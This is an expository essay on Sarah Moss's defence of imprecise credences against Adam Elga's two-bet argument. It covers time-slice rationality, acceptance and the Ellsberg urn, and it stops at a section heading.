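# Sarah Moss on acting with imprecise credences over time

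## Why does Elga think imprecise credences lead people to turn down sure money?

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational person has one exact credence for every claim she can consider. Many philosophers think this asks too much, and that a rational person's credence is sometimes imprecise: a range or set of numbers, none of which represents her opinion better than the others. In "Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp" (2010), Adam Elga argued that a person with imprecise credences could rationally refuse two bets that together guarantee a profit, and that rational credences must therefore be precise. Sarah Moss replied in "Credal Dilemmas" (Noûs, 2015). On Moss's theory, a person torn between several credences acts on the one she currently identifies with, and she may sometimes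 switch to another without new evidence.

### The stranger with the bag

Elga describes a stranger who walks up to someone in the street and pulls a regular tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should that person be that the next object will be toothpaste?

Other questions of this sort have easy answers. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, with no pattern in the results, a credence very close to 0.83 is right for the next toss. Even thin evidence can clearly support a particular credence. Hardly anyone knows anything about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet a credence near 0.5 seems right. With the bag, the onlooker has no frequencies or obvious symmetry to rely on. A credence of 0.54 is no better supported than 0.18 or 0.91, so it may seem that the onlooker should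 have a range instead, perhaps everything from 0.1 to 0.8.

Philosophers make this exact with probability functions. A probability function gives each proposition a number from 0 to 1, gives certainties 1, and, when two propositions can't both be true, gives the claim that one or the other is true the sum of their numbers. A single function represents a person with precise credences, while a set of functions, called her representor, represents a person with imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the representor to a committee whose members each have definite opinions. Anna Mahtani explains in *Imprecise Probabilities* that whatever all the members agree on is also true of the person. If every member thinks snow in London is more likely on New Year's Day than at midsummer, so does she. If they disagree about which of two claims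 is more likely, there may be no fact about which she thinks is more likely.

Isaac Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguishes two situations that a range like the onlooker's could describe. She may have an exact credence that nobody, herself included, has measured, in which case the set of functions is a list of guesses about it. Or she may know exactly what her opinion is and judge that, on her evidence, any single number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Only the second situation conflicts with the orthodox view. Levi calls this kind of credence "indeterminate", though most later writers say "imprecise". He thinks even superhuman reasoners ought sometimes to be in this state.

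James Joyce, another defender of imprecision, begins by distinguishing the balance of evidence from its weight. Suppose someone has two coins. She knows the first is fair and has seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, but she knows nothing about the bias of the second. Her evidence about each is balanced, and the orthodox view tends to assign heads 0.5 in both cases. But she has a lot of evidence about the first coin and none about the second. A representor can reflect this difference by containing only 0.5 for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of precision reply that precise credences also reflect it in how they respond to new evidence, since one more toss barely changes her credence about the first coin but changes her credence about the second a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but points out that it cannot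 explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the first coin, since both bets have the same expected value. That seems a fair answer if one thinks the preference is reasonable.

According to Mahtani, Joyce thinks credences should be no more precise than the evidence requires, which makes imprecision compulsory in cases like the bag. Others only permit it. Elga argues against the weaker claim, that imprecision is ever compatible with perfect rationality, so his argument threatens both views if it works. He leaves open that two rational people with the same evidence might have different credences, as long as each has an exact one, and he does not say that the evidence about the bag singles out one correct number.

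Elga's objection to imprecise credences is about action, but critics have also raised objections unrelated to betting. Miriam Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, argues that epistemologists who put accuracy at the centre of their theory must reject any requirement to have imprecise credences.

### Two bets and five dollars

The orthodox theory links belief to action through expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that it will come about, and the person should choose an option with the highest total. For simplicity, Elga supposes that the person cares only about money and values each dollar equally. A ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste is then worth $54 to someone whose credence is 0.54. If her credence instead runs from 0.1 to 0.8,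 different members of her representor value the ticket at anything from $10 to $80, and the theory doesn't give her a price to pay. A member sanctions an action if the action has the highest expected utility according to that member. A defender of imprecise credences needs a rule for determining what the person may do based on which actions the members sanction.

Elga tests candidate rules on a pair of bets. Let H be some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

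- Bet A: she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

A bookmaker offers her Bet A, waits for her answer, and immediately offers her Bet B. If she takes both, she wins $15 on one and loses $10 on the other, so she ends up $5 richer whether or not it rains. Writing p for a precise credence in H, the expected values are:

Bet A: −10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 25p

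Bet B: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

Bet A is worth taking when p is below 0.6, and Bet B when p is above 0.4. Their expected values always add up to 5, so at least one is always positive. She should therefore take at least one bet, whatever her precise credence.

| Credence in H | Value of Bet A | Value of Bet B | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $12.50 | −$7.50 | Accept A only |
| 0.3 | $7.50 | −$2.50 | Accept A only |
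| 0.5 | $2.50 | $2.50 | Accept both |
| 0.7 | −$2.50 | $7.50 | Accept B only |
| 0.8 | −$5 | $10 | Accept B only |

Now suppose her credence in H is the range from 0.1 to 0.8. Refusing Bet A is rational given any credence in that range above 0.6, and refusing Bet B is rational given any below 0.4. It is natural to conclude that each bet is optional for her, so she may refuse one and then the other, even though no single credence in the range would make it rational to refuse both.

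Elga says that a suitable pair of bets exists for any imprecise credence, however narrow its range. One way to build such a pair is to choose two numbers inside the range and set the odds so that Bet A breaks even at the higher number and Bet B at the lower. For a credence between 0.49 and 0.51, each bet could win $50.50 or lose $49.50, and taking both would guarantee a profit of $1.

Elga rules out circumstances that could justify refusing both bets. The person knows from the start that both bets are coming. She neither gains nor loses evidence about H, and she does not reinterpret her evidence or change her mind about H for any other reason. (This last condition will matter because Moss's reply relies on a kind of change of mind.) Taking a bet has no influence on whether H is true. Elga's main premise is that, under these conditions, a perfectly rational person will accept at least one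 of the bets. She need not accept both, because with a credence of 0.9 in H, Bet B alone has an expected value of $12.50, which is more than the certain $5 she would get from accepting both. But if she refuses both, she gets nothing when she could have had the $5, and she can tell this before the first bet is offered.

Elga admits that he has no further argument to offer someone who rejects the premise, and simply asks the reader to picture such a person vividly. The premise is very plausible, but it compares two whole courses of action, and she never turns down a sure $5 in any single choice. Although she seems to have been foolish, it is hard to say when. When she refuses Bet A, she can still take Bet B. By the time the bookmaker offers Bet B, she can no longer get the sure $5, and accepting may cost her $10.

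### Rules that ask for too little or too much

The simplest rule would permit an action only if it is permissible according to every member. John Roberts (2013) points out in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that this rule fails because, in many ordinary situations, it forbids whatever the person does. Accepting Bet A is wrong according to some members and refusing it is wrong according to others, so the rule would forbid both.

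The permissive rule goes to the other extreme and permits any action that at least one member sanctions, whatever the person chose before. It therefore permits both refusals, and Elga thinks that this sinks it. He finds the same consequence in the theories of several decision theorists, among them Peter Walley, I. J. Good and Levi. (His original list included maximin expected utility, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected utility across the representor is highest, but Elga, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdrew that charge.)

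Levi saw this consequence and accepted it. On his theory, a rational person chooses among the options that come out best according to at least one probability function in her set, and may then apply further tests, such as comparing worst outcomes. If her values add no further test, she may refuse both bets. In a passage that Elga quotes, Levi writes that there is "not the slightest obligation" to use the same probabilities in two distinct choices. He was discussing an urn with thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, but would rather bet on black-or-yellow than on red-or-yellow for the same prize. No single probability function supports both preferences, but Levi sees nothing wrong with having both when the person considers each choice on its own.

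Levi is stricter about options that a person faces together. In a later example, in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) considers one gamble that wins $55 or loses $45 depending on which of two hypotheses is true, and another with the payoffs reversed. If a person can take either gamble or neither, he says she must take one, because every probability function in her set gives at least one of them a positive expected value. If she is offered only one gamble, she may refuse it. Levi's leniency therefore covers separate choices, such as Elga's bets, which are offered a few seconds apart. Elga thinks that gap is far too slight to excuse her for refusing both. As Elga reports it, Levi disagrees because requiring consistency across separate choices would impose "an excessive rigidity" on judgments of probability.

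Strict rules avoid the trouble by extracting exact betting odds from the range. According to the midpoint rule, someone whose credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8 should bet as if it were 0.45. She then accepts both bets, which have expected values of $3.75 and $1.25. But she must also value the $100 toothpaste ticket at exactly $45. Elga replies that if the evidence about the bag is too unspecific to justify a credence of 0.45, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of exactly $45. Roberts argues more bluntly that if a person's dispositions to act reveal her credences, there may be no real difference between following a strict rule and having precise credences.

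The midpoint rule can also lead people to accept a sure loss. Elga had claimed that people who follow it bet just as if they had precise credences, but he later conceded, crediting Moss, that this is false. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win a race, and a person's representor contains every probability function that gives each horse at least 0.1. Her probability for each horse then ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, with a midpoint of 0.45. The three midpoints add up to 1.35, although the probabilities of the three outcomes must add up to 1. For each horse, she would pay up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it wins, so she would pay up to $135 for a certain return of $100. This problem doesn't appear in bets on H and its negation, because those midpoints, 0.45 and 0.55, add up to 1. She could avoid the incoherence by picking one member of her representor and always betting by it, but then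 she would act exactly like someone with a precise credence, and Elga's complaint about the toothpaste ticket would fully apply to her.

### Sally and the bet she already refused

A better rule would forbid refusing both bets but leave Bet B optional for someone offered only that bet. Elga can think of only three kinds of rule that would do this. Under all of them, having refused Bet A affects whether someone may refuse Bet B.

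One proposal is that acting narrows a person's credence. When she refuses Bet A, the members of her representor that do not sanction the refusal drop out, and her range for H shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.8. Every remaining member gives Bet B an expected value of at least $5, so she must accept it. Elga objects that she has learned nothing about H. Someone unsure about rain, for example, could reasonably wear either an uncomfortable poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. On the narrowing proposal, putting on the poncho would make her confident that it will rain, and putting on the jacket would make her confident that it won't, even though she has learned only what she is wearing. This looks like a decisive objection to narrowing as a rule about belief.

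Under the planning proposal, someone who refuses Bet A keeps the same beliefs but plans at that moment to accept Bet B, and carries out the plan unless something unforeseen happens. Elga answers with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence about rain. In one version, Sally has refused Bet A and the bookmaker now offers her Bet B. In the other, he offers her Bet B and never mentions Bet A. In both versions, accepting Bet B brings her $15 if it rains and costs her $10 if it stays dry, refusing brings her nothing, and her opinion about rain is the same. Under the planning proposal, she may refuse Bet B in the second version but not in the first. But the two choices are alike in every respect Sally cares about, so Elga concludes that the same choices must be rational in both.

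Someone might object that only a Sally who has refused Bet A would be breaking a plan. Elga replies that if she minds breaking plans, she cares about something besides money, and the case is a different one. If she doesn't mind, he finds it mysterious why the plan should bind her, and he thinks a bare prohibition on breaking plans is no more credible than one on breaking mirrors. Resolute choice theorists such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen disagree, because people who keep their plans sometimes satisfy their desires better than people who reconsider. Elga notes their view without trying to settle the dispute. It isn't obvious that Sally's case supports them, though, since keeping the plan can't bring back the $5 she gave up by refusing Bet A, and it gets her Bet B, on which she may lose $10.

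The remaining proposal, which Elga adapts from Caspar Hare and Brian Weatherson, is that a sequence of actions can be irrational even when each action in it is rational. Sally may refuse either bet, but not both, since no member ranks that sequence highest. This seems to treat her alike in both versions, because refusing Bet B is a permissible action in each. Elga replies that a perfectly rational person must avoid irrational sequences as well as irrational actions. Refusing Bet B completes an irrational sequence if Sally has already refused Bet A, but not if she never had the chance to take Bet A. So what she must do to count as perfectly rational still depends on a past offer that makes no difference to anything she cares about.

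The reply rests on the principle that Sally's past choices cannot affect what rationality requires of her now unless they change her beliefs, her desires or the consequences of her options. A defender of the sequence proposal could deny this principle and say that people can judge a series of choices foolish even when the last one, taken alone, would have been fine. Elga's main premise is itself a judgment about a series of choices. But he can keep both the premise and the principle. Someone with a precise credence who rationally refuses Bet A must have a credence in H of at least 0.6. That credence gives Bet B an expected value of at least $5, whether or not anyone had offered her Bet A. So she can avoid foolishly refusing both bets without considering her past choices. Elga finds no acceptable rule that guarantees this for someone with an imprecise credence, so he concludes that perfect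 rationality requires precise credences.

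## How does Moss say a person with imprecise credences should act?

Moss begins by rejecting the principle that someone who has refused the first bet of a good pair, and has learned nothing relevant since, cannot rationally refuse the second. A good pair is two bets, such as Elga's Bets A and B, that together guarantee a profit to anyone who accepts both. The principle sounds almost as obvious as Elga's own premise, but it applies to anyone who gets no new evidence, not only to people whose opinion stays fixed between the two offers. Moss thinks it is false because people can change their minds without new evidence and are sometimes reasonable when they do.

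### Army, church and bus tickets

Moss's counterexamples are about values. In one, taken from the philosopher John Broome, a person must choose between a career in the army and one in the church. She values both and can't say that either is better, or that they are equally good. Suppose she picks the army. Later, having learned nothing new about either life, she has a change of heart and enters the church, perhaps in a worse position than if she had gone there directly. Few people would call her irrational for that alone.

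In the other case, a person with an elderly mother is torn between two ways of living, one of which calls for bus tickets and the other for air miles. She can trade five bus tickets for 5,000 miles, but refuses. After a change of heart, she can trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets, and refuses again. Making both trades would have left her with the same number of miles and one more ticket, so refusing both leaves her one ticket worse off for certain, just as refusing both of Elga's bets leaves a person $5 worse off. Moss thinks both refusals may still be rational.

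Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, describes a similar loss. Someone has no preference between a scuba trip to Australia and a safari in Botswana, and adding $50 to either trip wouldn't give her one. The tickets are in separate boxes, and she first decides which box gets an extra $50, then later takes one. If she puts the money with the scuba ticket and then takes the safari, she ends up with $50 less than if she had put the money with the safari ticket, although her preferences permitted each step. She looks sillier than the people in Moss's cases, I think because nothing suggests that she changed her mind between the two steps.

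 That contrast helps Moss, since it suggests that a change of heart is what excuses the loss.

### Torn between credences

Moss holds that we should treat people torn by their imprecise credences as we treat people torn by their values. In an interview with Marshall, in *saving wittgenstein credence knowledge and semantics*, she discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a man torn between staying with his mother and going to war. He might buy a uniform, then change his mind and stay at home, which leaves him worse off than if he had acted on consistent values from the start. Moss wouldn't necessarily call him irrational. She then imagines someone who cares only about being an effective soldier, but whose evidence leaves it completely open whether the army or the navy is more effective. He may also be torn, because he faces a credal dilemma, in which different actions are best according to different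 members of his representor. Standard decision theory doesn't settle what either man should do, and Moss thinks we should be equally forgiving if the second one changes his mind.

Bernard Williams's contrast between conflicting beliefs and conflicting desires seems to count against this. When someone discovers that two of her beliefs conflict, at least one of them tends to weaken, since they can't both be true, but discovering a conflict between desires has no such effect. The man who stays with his mother can go on wanting to fight, and can regret that he didn't. If credences are like beliefs in this respect, a person torn between two of them should try to resolve the conflict rather than act first on one and then on the other.

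Moss answers that a credal dilemma can persist, as a conflict of desires can. Someone who notices that her evidence favours neither 0.3 nor 0.7 as a credence in rain hasn't discovered a mistake, so she has no reason to trust either number less. Anyone who thinks that evidence always supports an exact credence will reject this answer, but Moss is defending people who already accept imprecise credences. They also say that the evidence about the stranger's bag supports no exact credence. The two kinds of dilemma still differ in that there is a fact about whether it will rain, but someone who has to bet today won't learn it until tomorrow.

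### Acting on one credence at a time

A person can be torn over her values, her credences or both, so Moss represents her state of mind by a set of pairs. Each pair consists of a credence function and a value function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is. Together, the two functions determine the expected utility of every option. Unlike an ordinary representor, Moss's model also says that each time the person acts, she identifies with one pair and must choose an option with the highest expected utility according to it. The other pairs remain part of her state of mind but don't guide her present choice.

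Elga's bettor cares only about money, so her pairs differ only in their credences. Suppose these run from 0.1 to 0.8 for H, and she identifies with 0.7 when the bookmaker offers Bet A:

Bet A at 0.7: 15 − (25 × 0.7) = −$2.50

She refuses. Then, without new evidence, she comes to identify with 0.3, and he offers Bet B:

Bet B at 0.3: (25 × 0.3) − 10 = −$2.50

She refuses again. Each time she did what was best according to the credence she identified with, yet she has missed a guaranteed $5. If she had stayed at 0.7, she would have valued Bet B at $7.50 and accepted it. If she had instead started at 0.3 and moved to 0.7, she would have accepted both bets.

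At any one moment, this person bets just like someone with a precise credence. On Moss's theory, though, the evidence doesn't settle the price she should pay. Someone who identifies with 0.45 should pay up to $45 for the toothpaste ticket, but the same evidence would have allowed her to identify with 0.2 and pay no more than $20. In this respect the theory differs from the midpoint rule, which Elga criticised for deriving an exact price for the ticket from unspecific evidence.

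Moss needs to claim only that switching can be rational. The principle about good pairs allows no exceptions, so one rational case of refusing both bets refutes it. The stronger claim, that switching is always rational for someone in a dilemma, would be much harder to defend. But if only some switches are rational, a full theory should specify which ones, and the set of pairs doesn't do that.

### Suspicious changes of heart

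People judge some changes of heart more harshly than others. Someone who leaves the army for the church after ten years gets more sympathy than someone who leaves after ten minutes, and someone who goes back and forth every week gets even less. People are also suspicious of convenient changes, such as when a man cares most about his mother whenever his regiment is about to march, and most about his regiment whenever she needs looking after.

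Moss can explain these reactions by treating speed, repetition and convenience as evidence that no real change of mind has taken place, not as irrational in themselves. If the bettor still identifies with 0.7 when she refuses Bet B, she is irrational on Moss's theory, because she should value the bet at $7.50. An observer who sees her refuse both bets within a few seconds may well suspect that she still identifies with 0.7. The lost money alone couldn't explain why we react differently to quick and slow changes of mind, because both can cost the same amount.

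Fickle Frank, a physicist Hedden invents in *Time-Slice Rationality*, is a harder case for this explanation. At breakfast Frank is fairly sure of one interpretation of quantum mechanics, and by afternoon tea he has moved through two others to a fourth. He has no new evidence, and although he really does change his mind each time, he still seems irrational. Moss could reply that Frank isn't torn between the interpretations but convinced of each in turn, and that his evidence can't support all of those convictions. Someone who stayed torn, and changed only which interpretation she relied on in planning her experiments, would seem much less foolish. But if she changed every few seconds, many people would still think something had gone wrong, however sincere she was.

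### Does Elga's bettor have room to switch?

Moss's verdict on Elga's case depends on what his stipulations rule out. If they rule out new evidence but leave the bettor free to switch credences, she may rationally refuse both bets, just as the woman with the bus tickets may refuse both trades. If they also rule out switching, she identifies with the same credence throughout and must accept at least one bet. Moss can therefore agree that refusing both seems irrational when we imagine someone whose mind doesn't change.

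Elga's wording supports the stricter reading. He stipulates that the bettor won't change her mind about how to "interpret, assess, or respond to" her existing evidence. Moss leaves this sentence out when she quotes him. Moving from 0.7 to 0.3 looks like a change in how the bettor responds to her evidence. Moss could say that the bettor's response is the whole range, which hasn't changed, but this seems a strained reading of a passage meant to rule out every change of opinion about H.

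On the stricter reading, Moss and Elga agree about what Sally must do. Elga's argument also needs the claim that no acceptable rule for imprecise credences gives this result. Moss's theory gives it without the fault Elga found in the planning and sequence proposals, because what Sally must do depends on the credence she identifies with now, not on her past choices. If that credence is 0.7, she must accept Bet B, even if nobody ever offered her Bet A.

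Elga might object that rationality ought to keep the bettor at 0.7, whereas only his stipulation does. But he faces a similar problem if, as he allows, the same evidence can permit several precise credences. A person who moved from exactly 0.7 to exactly 0.3 would also refuse both bets, and his requirement that credences be precise doesn't forbid the move. He acknowledges in a footnote that this requirement may be difficult to combine with such permissiveness, but he doesn't pursue the issue.

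### Rationality at a time

In "Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy" (2015), Moss defends time-slice epistemology, a broader view that supports her treatment of the bets. On this view, what is rational for a person at a time depends only on her mental states at that time. So if refusing Bet B is rational for someone with certain mental states, it is rational for anyone with those states, including someone who has just refused Bet A.

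Moss told Marshall that almost everyone rejected this view until recently. If someone believed yesterday that squirrels can swim and has learned nothing about squirrels since, it would be irrational for her to drop the belief today. Moss's explanation is that at every moment a person should believe what her evidence supports, so if the evidence stays the same, what she should believe does too. This replaces the obvious explanation, a rule that people should keep their beliefs until new evidence comes in. On Moss's account, a person in a credal dilemma should keep the same range of credences, but she doesn't have to keep identifying with one particular member of it, because the evidence never favoured that member over the rest.

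Brian Hedden, an ally of Moss, defends a time-slice view. On this view, a person's attitudes at other times have no direct bearing on what she should believe now, and her beliefs about those attitudes matter in the same way as her beliefs about other people's. One of his arguments uses a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body in New York and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original traveller. Hedden thinks we can know what each duplicate should believe without settling that question, because only the evidence each now has matters. The same reasoning counts against the principle about good pairs. On that principle, if the traveller refused Bet A just before she left, we would have to settle whether the Los Angeles duplicate is the original traveller to know whether the duplicate may refuse Bet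 B.

Hedden also explains how a series of rational choices can end in a foreseeable loss. He compares a person at two times to the two prisoners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. We don't conclude that either prisoner is irrational. Hedden holds that only the decisions a person can make at a given moment can be judged rational or irrational. A sequence of actions spread over time isn't such a decision, though deciding now on a whole sequence can be. If the bettor believes she can settle both answers in advance, she shouldn't decide to refuse both, because accepting both is worth $5 more according to every member of her representor. If she can't bind her later self, deciding on both answers now isn't an option for her.

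Hedden agrees with Moss only in part. He says that Elga's argument begs the question against time-slice views, and cites Moss's work as another defence of imprecise credences on such a view. But he thinks that each body of evidence permits only one state of opinion, which may be imprecise, and that a person who adopts a single member of her representor as her own opinion goes beyond her evidence. Moss's bettor keeps the same representor throughout, which is consistent with Hedden's view. He could also approve of her identifying with 0.7, but only if that doesn't amount to adopting it as her opinion.

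Some philosophers think rationality does make demands over time. Abelard Podgorski argues that it governs extended processes such as reasoning. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that any such demands could derive from more basic ones about single times. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Neither proposal clearly implies that the bettor is irrational, since the bettor need not have planned to accept Bet B. Hedden still treats the time slice as "the locus of rationality", as he told Dizikes in *Using reason, again and again* (2026).

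### Liberal and Restrictive

Moss's rule for action, Liberal, is a version of the permissive rule. It permits an action if at least one member of the person's set of credence functions sanctions it, whatever she did before. Its rival, Restrictive, permits an action only if some single member sanctions both it and all her earlier actions. Restrictive comes from Robbie Williams's *Decision Making Under Indeterminacy*, which describes a kind of "bookkeeping" that keeps a person's actions at different times from conflicting.

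The rules differ on Bet B. No member permits refusing both bets, so under Restrictive a person who has refused Bet A must accept Bet B. Unlike the narrowing proposal, Restrictive doesn't change her credence, which still runs from 0.1 to 0.8.

Restrictive is incompatible with time-slice epistemology because it requires even someone who has completely forgotten refusing Bet A to accept Bet B. A defender could amend the rule so that only remembered actions count. Memories are present mental states, so the amended rule is compatible with time-slice epistemology, and Moss needs other reasons to reject it.

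Having chosen the army can matter because the person has made promises or would feel ashamed to leave. Those facts affect what she values or what will happen if she goes. Apart from them, her earlier choice seems to be no reason to choose the army again. Elga can hardly object to this, because he used the same idea against the planning proposal. He and Moss agree that Sally's earlier refusal shouldn't affect what she may do now. He concludes that she needs a precise credence, while Moss concludes that she may sometimes refuse both bets.

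Moss also points out that rational people may ignore costs they can no longer avoid. The bettor who refused Bet A can't recover the sure $5, so she may consider Bet B on its merits. This is a good defence of the second refusal, but a weaker answer to the complaint that she could foresee the loss before refusing either bet. To answer that complaint, Moss needs something like Hedden's claim that sequences of choices are neither rational nor irrational.

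Her remaining argument is that orthodox decision theory already lets people switch for no reason. A person whose credence in H is exactly 0.6 gives Bet A an expected value of zero, so she may accept or refuse it. If the bookmaker offers her the same bet twice, she may refuse it the first time and accept it the second, though nothing has changed. Moss infers that switching for no reason is not in itself irrational, and for ties this is plainly right. But a person with one precise credence may never refuse both of Elga's bets, because their expected values always add up to $5. When one bet is worth nothing to her, the other is worth $5 and she must accept it. The comparison with ties therefore supports switching in general, but not the switch that costs the bettor a sure $5.

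## What is it to identify with a precise credence, and can it explain every reasonable choice?

When Moss's bettor identifies with 0.7 and refuses Bet A, she acts exactly as she would if her credence in rain were 0.7. A critic may say that 0.7 is her credence, and that Moss has described someone who always has a precise credence and sometimes changes it without new evidence.

In "Credal Dilemmas", Moss replies that whether a person acts on the credence she "identifies with" or the one she "has" is "a distinction without a difference". On either description, Moss can still say that someone who refuses both bets without learning anything is rational, which is her main point. But she concedes much of what Elga wanted, because if identifying with 0.7 is the same as having a credence of 0.7, Moss's bettor has a precise credence whenever she acts.

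### Accepting a probability

Lennertz (2022) gives a better reply in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*. He argues that to identify with a credence of 0.7 in rain is to accept that the probability of rain is 0.7. To accept something, in this sense, is to take it for granted in a particular inquiry or decision, whether or not one believes it. Jonathan Cohen gives the example of a lawyer who accepts in her work that her client is innocent, although she doesn't believe it. Michael Bratman gives an example closer to Moss's case, in which subcontractors on a building project each estimate a range of prices, and the planner accepts that every job will cost the top price in its range.

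Bratman contrasts acceptance with belief. People's beliefs aim at truth, stay the same from one context to the next, and ought to fit together, and people can't normally choose them. People can accept something for practical reasons and partly at will, and they can accept it in one context but not in another, even if what they accept in different contexts doesn't fit together. Moss needs identification to have these features of acceptance. On Lennertz's account, a bettor who moves from 0.7 to 0.3 changes what she takes for granted, but her opinion about rain is still the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8.

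Accepting 0.7 and having a credence of 0.7 should lead to different behaviour outside the bet. The lawyer who accepts in court that her client is innocent may still refuse to leave the client alone with her jewellery. Similarly, the bettor needn't tell a friend that rain is 70% likely, and if she hears a forecast, she will revise her whole range of credences. Someone who thinks credences are just dispositions to act may be unconvinced, but he seems committed to saying that the lawyer believes her client is innocent whenever she is in court.

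Lennertz also avoids a special rule for imprecise credences. He relies on a general rule that people should act on what they rationally accept, which covers the lawyer as well as the bettor. There are limits both to what someone can accept, since nobody can plan on surviving without air, and to what it is rational to accept. Moss doubts that people can keep switching rapidly between credences. Lennertz is less sure that they can't, but says that doing so within a single decision would be irrational, because someone who keeps changing what she takes for granted can't deliberate properly. This gives Moss a reason to criticise even sincere switching if it is too frequent.

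It matters to Moss's defence that the bettor doesn't come to have the credences she acts on. If she did, she might move from the range to 0.7, back to the range after refusing Bet A, and then to 0.3. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, argue that without new evidence it is permissible to narrow a range to one of its members but irrational to widen a precise credence into a range. They assume that rational belief aims at accuracy, which they judge by the guesses a person's credences permit. Suppose someone's credence in rain is 0.4 and she must guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. She should guess heads, but if she widened her credence to a range from 0.3 to 0.7, she could guess either. By her current credence, then, widening could only make her guesses worse. Someone who already has the range has no such reason to avoid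 narrowing it.

They use this to explain what Delia does wrong. Her credence in intelligent life on other planets is 0.1, but she would enjoy believing in it, so she widens her credence to the range from 0 to 1 and then narrows it to 0.9. If their argument is right, a bettor who really adopted 0.7 couldn't return to the range without new evidence. Nor could she move straight to 0.3, because someone with a credence of 0.7 expects 0.3 to be less accurate. She would therefore have to accept Bet B. Lennertz's bettor avoids the problem because her credence never narrows or widens.

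### Ellsberg's urn

Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, raises a different problem for Moss. He uses the urn that Levi discussed, here with thirty red marbles and an unknown mix of sixty blue and yellow ones. A person chooses between a bet on red and a bet on blue, and a moment later between a bet on "not red" and a bet on "not blue". Each pair concerns a separate draw, the first marble goes back before the second draw, and she makes both choices before learning either result. If each bet pays $1 and b is the probability of blue, the expected values are:

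| Bet | Wins on | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 marbles | 1/3 |
| Blue | Unknown number | b |
| Not red | 60 marbles | 2/3 |
| Not blue | Unknown number | 1 − b |

Someone who maximises expected value will prefer red to blue only if b is below 1/3. She will prefer "not red" to "not blue" only if 2/3 is greater than 1 − b, so b must be above 1/3. Yet many people have both preferences, because in each case they know the odds of the bet they prefer.

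Moss could say that such a person identifies with a low probability of blue for the first choice and a high one for the second. But someone who prefers known odds would probably give the same answers if we kept asking her the two questions in turn. On Moss's theory she would have to switch every few seconds, always in the direction that suited the question, and Moss treats quick, repeated and convenient switches as suspicious. If Moss allows them here, it is hard to see why she should doubt them when someone quickly refuses both of Elga's bets, but otherwise she must condemn a pattern of choice that many people find reasonable. It also seems wrong to describe these people as switching, since they need not feel any change of heart and could say that they did the same thing both times by avoiding the bet with unknown odds.

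A person could make both choices while identifying with a credence of exactly 1/3 throughout, since each choice would then be a tie. Bradley replies that someone who really prefers known odds would still choose them if the other bet paid slightly more. Someone who chooses a bet that pays $1 on red over one that pays $1.01 on blue isn't just breaking a tie.

Moss could instead deny that the preferences are rational. Bradley admits that he has no decisive argument against this, and notes that some experiments have found less aversion to unknown odds than researchers often claim. But philosophers often use Ellsberg's urn to motivate imprecise credences, so defenders of imprecise credences would weaken their own case by calling the preferences irrational. The objection doesn't favour Elga either, because no precise credence supports both preferences.

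### The context or the draw

Lennertz replies that whether a switch is fickle depends on the context of inquiry, not the time between choices. A student can accept Newton's laws in a mechanics class at noon and Einstein's in a cosmology class at one every day without being fickle. She would be fickle if she changed laws halfway through a problem. Lennertz thinks the two choices about the urn belong to different inquiries, because the same preference for known odds leads a person to assume a low probability of blue in the first and a high one in the second. He says Elga's bets are "of the same kind", so switching between them would be fickle.

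This test doesn't distinguish the two cases. Someone who is wary of unknown odds could refuse Bet A on the assumption that rain is likely, since rain would cost her $10, and refuse Bet B on the assumption that rain is unlikely. Here too, one constant attitude leads to opposite assumptions. Lennertz might answer that only the urn case offers a choice between known and unknown odds. But refusing one of Elga's bets brings $0 for certain, so that choice is also between a known prospect and an unknown one.

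Bradley suggests another difference, which he leaves others to develop. Elga's bets both depend on the same event, while the bets on the urn depend on two separate draws. Suppose a person likes known odds so much that she chooses $1 on red over $1.10 on blue, and $1 on "not red" over $1.10 on "not blue". If both choices concerned the same draw, she would win $1 whatever happened, while the two bets she turned down would together have paid $1.10. She would give up a sure ten cents, much as Elga's bettor gives up a sure $5. With separate draws, both of the bets she turned down might have lost, so she doesn't give up a sure gain.

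This is a principled difference, but Moss can't easily use it. It depends on the combined result of the two choices, whereas she judges each choice by the person's mental state at the time. On her theory, the verdict in both cases depends on whether the person really switches. Moss could allow that people sometimes switch quickly and sincerely in both cases, and that they are then rational to refuse both of Elga's bets. Her argument against Elga would still work, but she would lose part of her explanation of why refusing both bets within a few seconds looks so foolish.

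### Choices that no member sanctions

In Elga's case and Ellsberg's, each choice taken separately is permissible according to at least one member. A different problem arises for Liberal when a choice seems reasonable but is not permissible according to any member.

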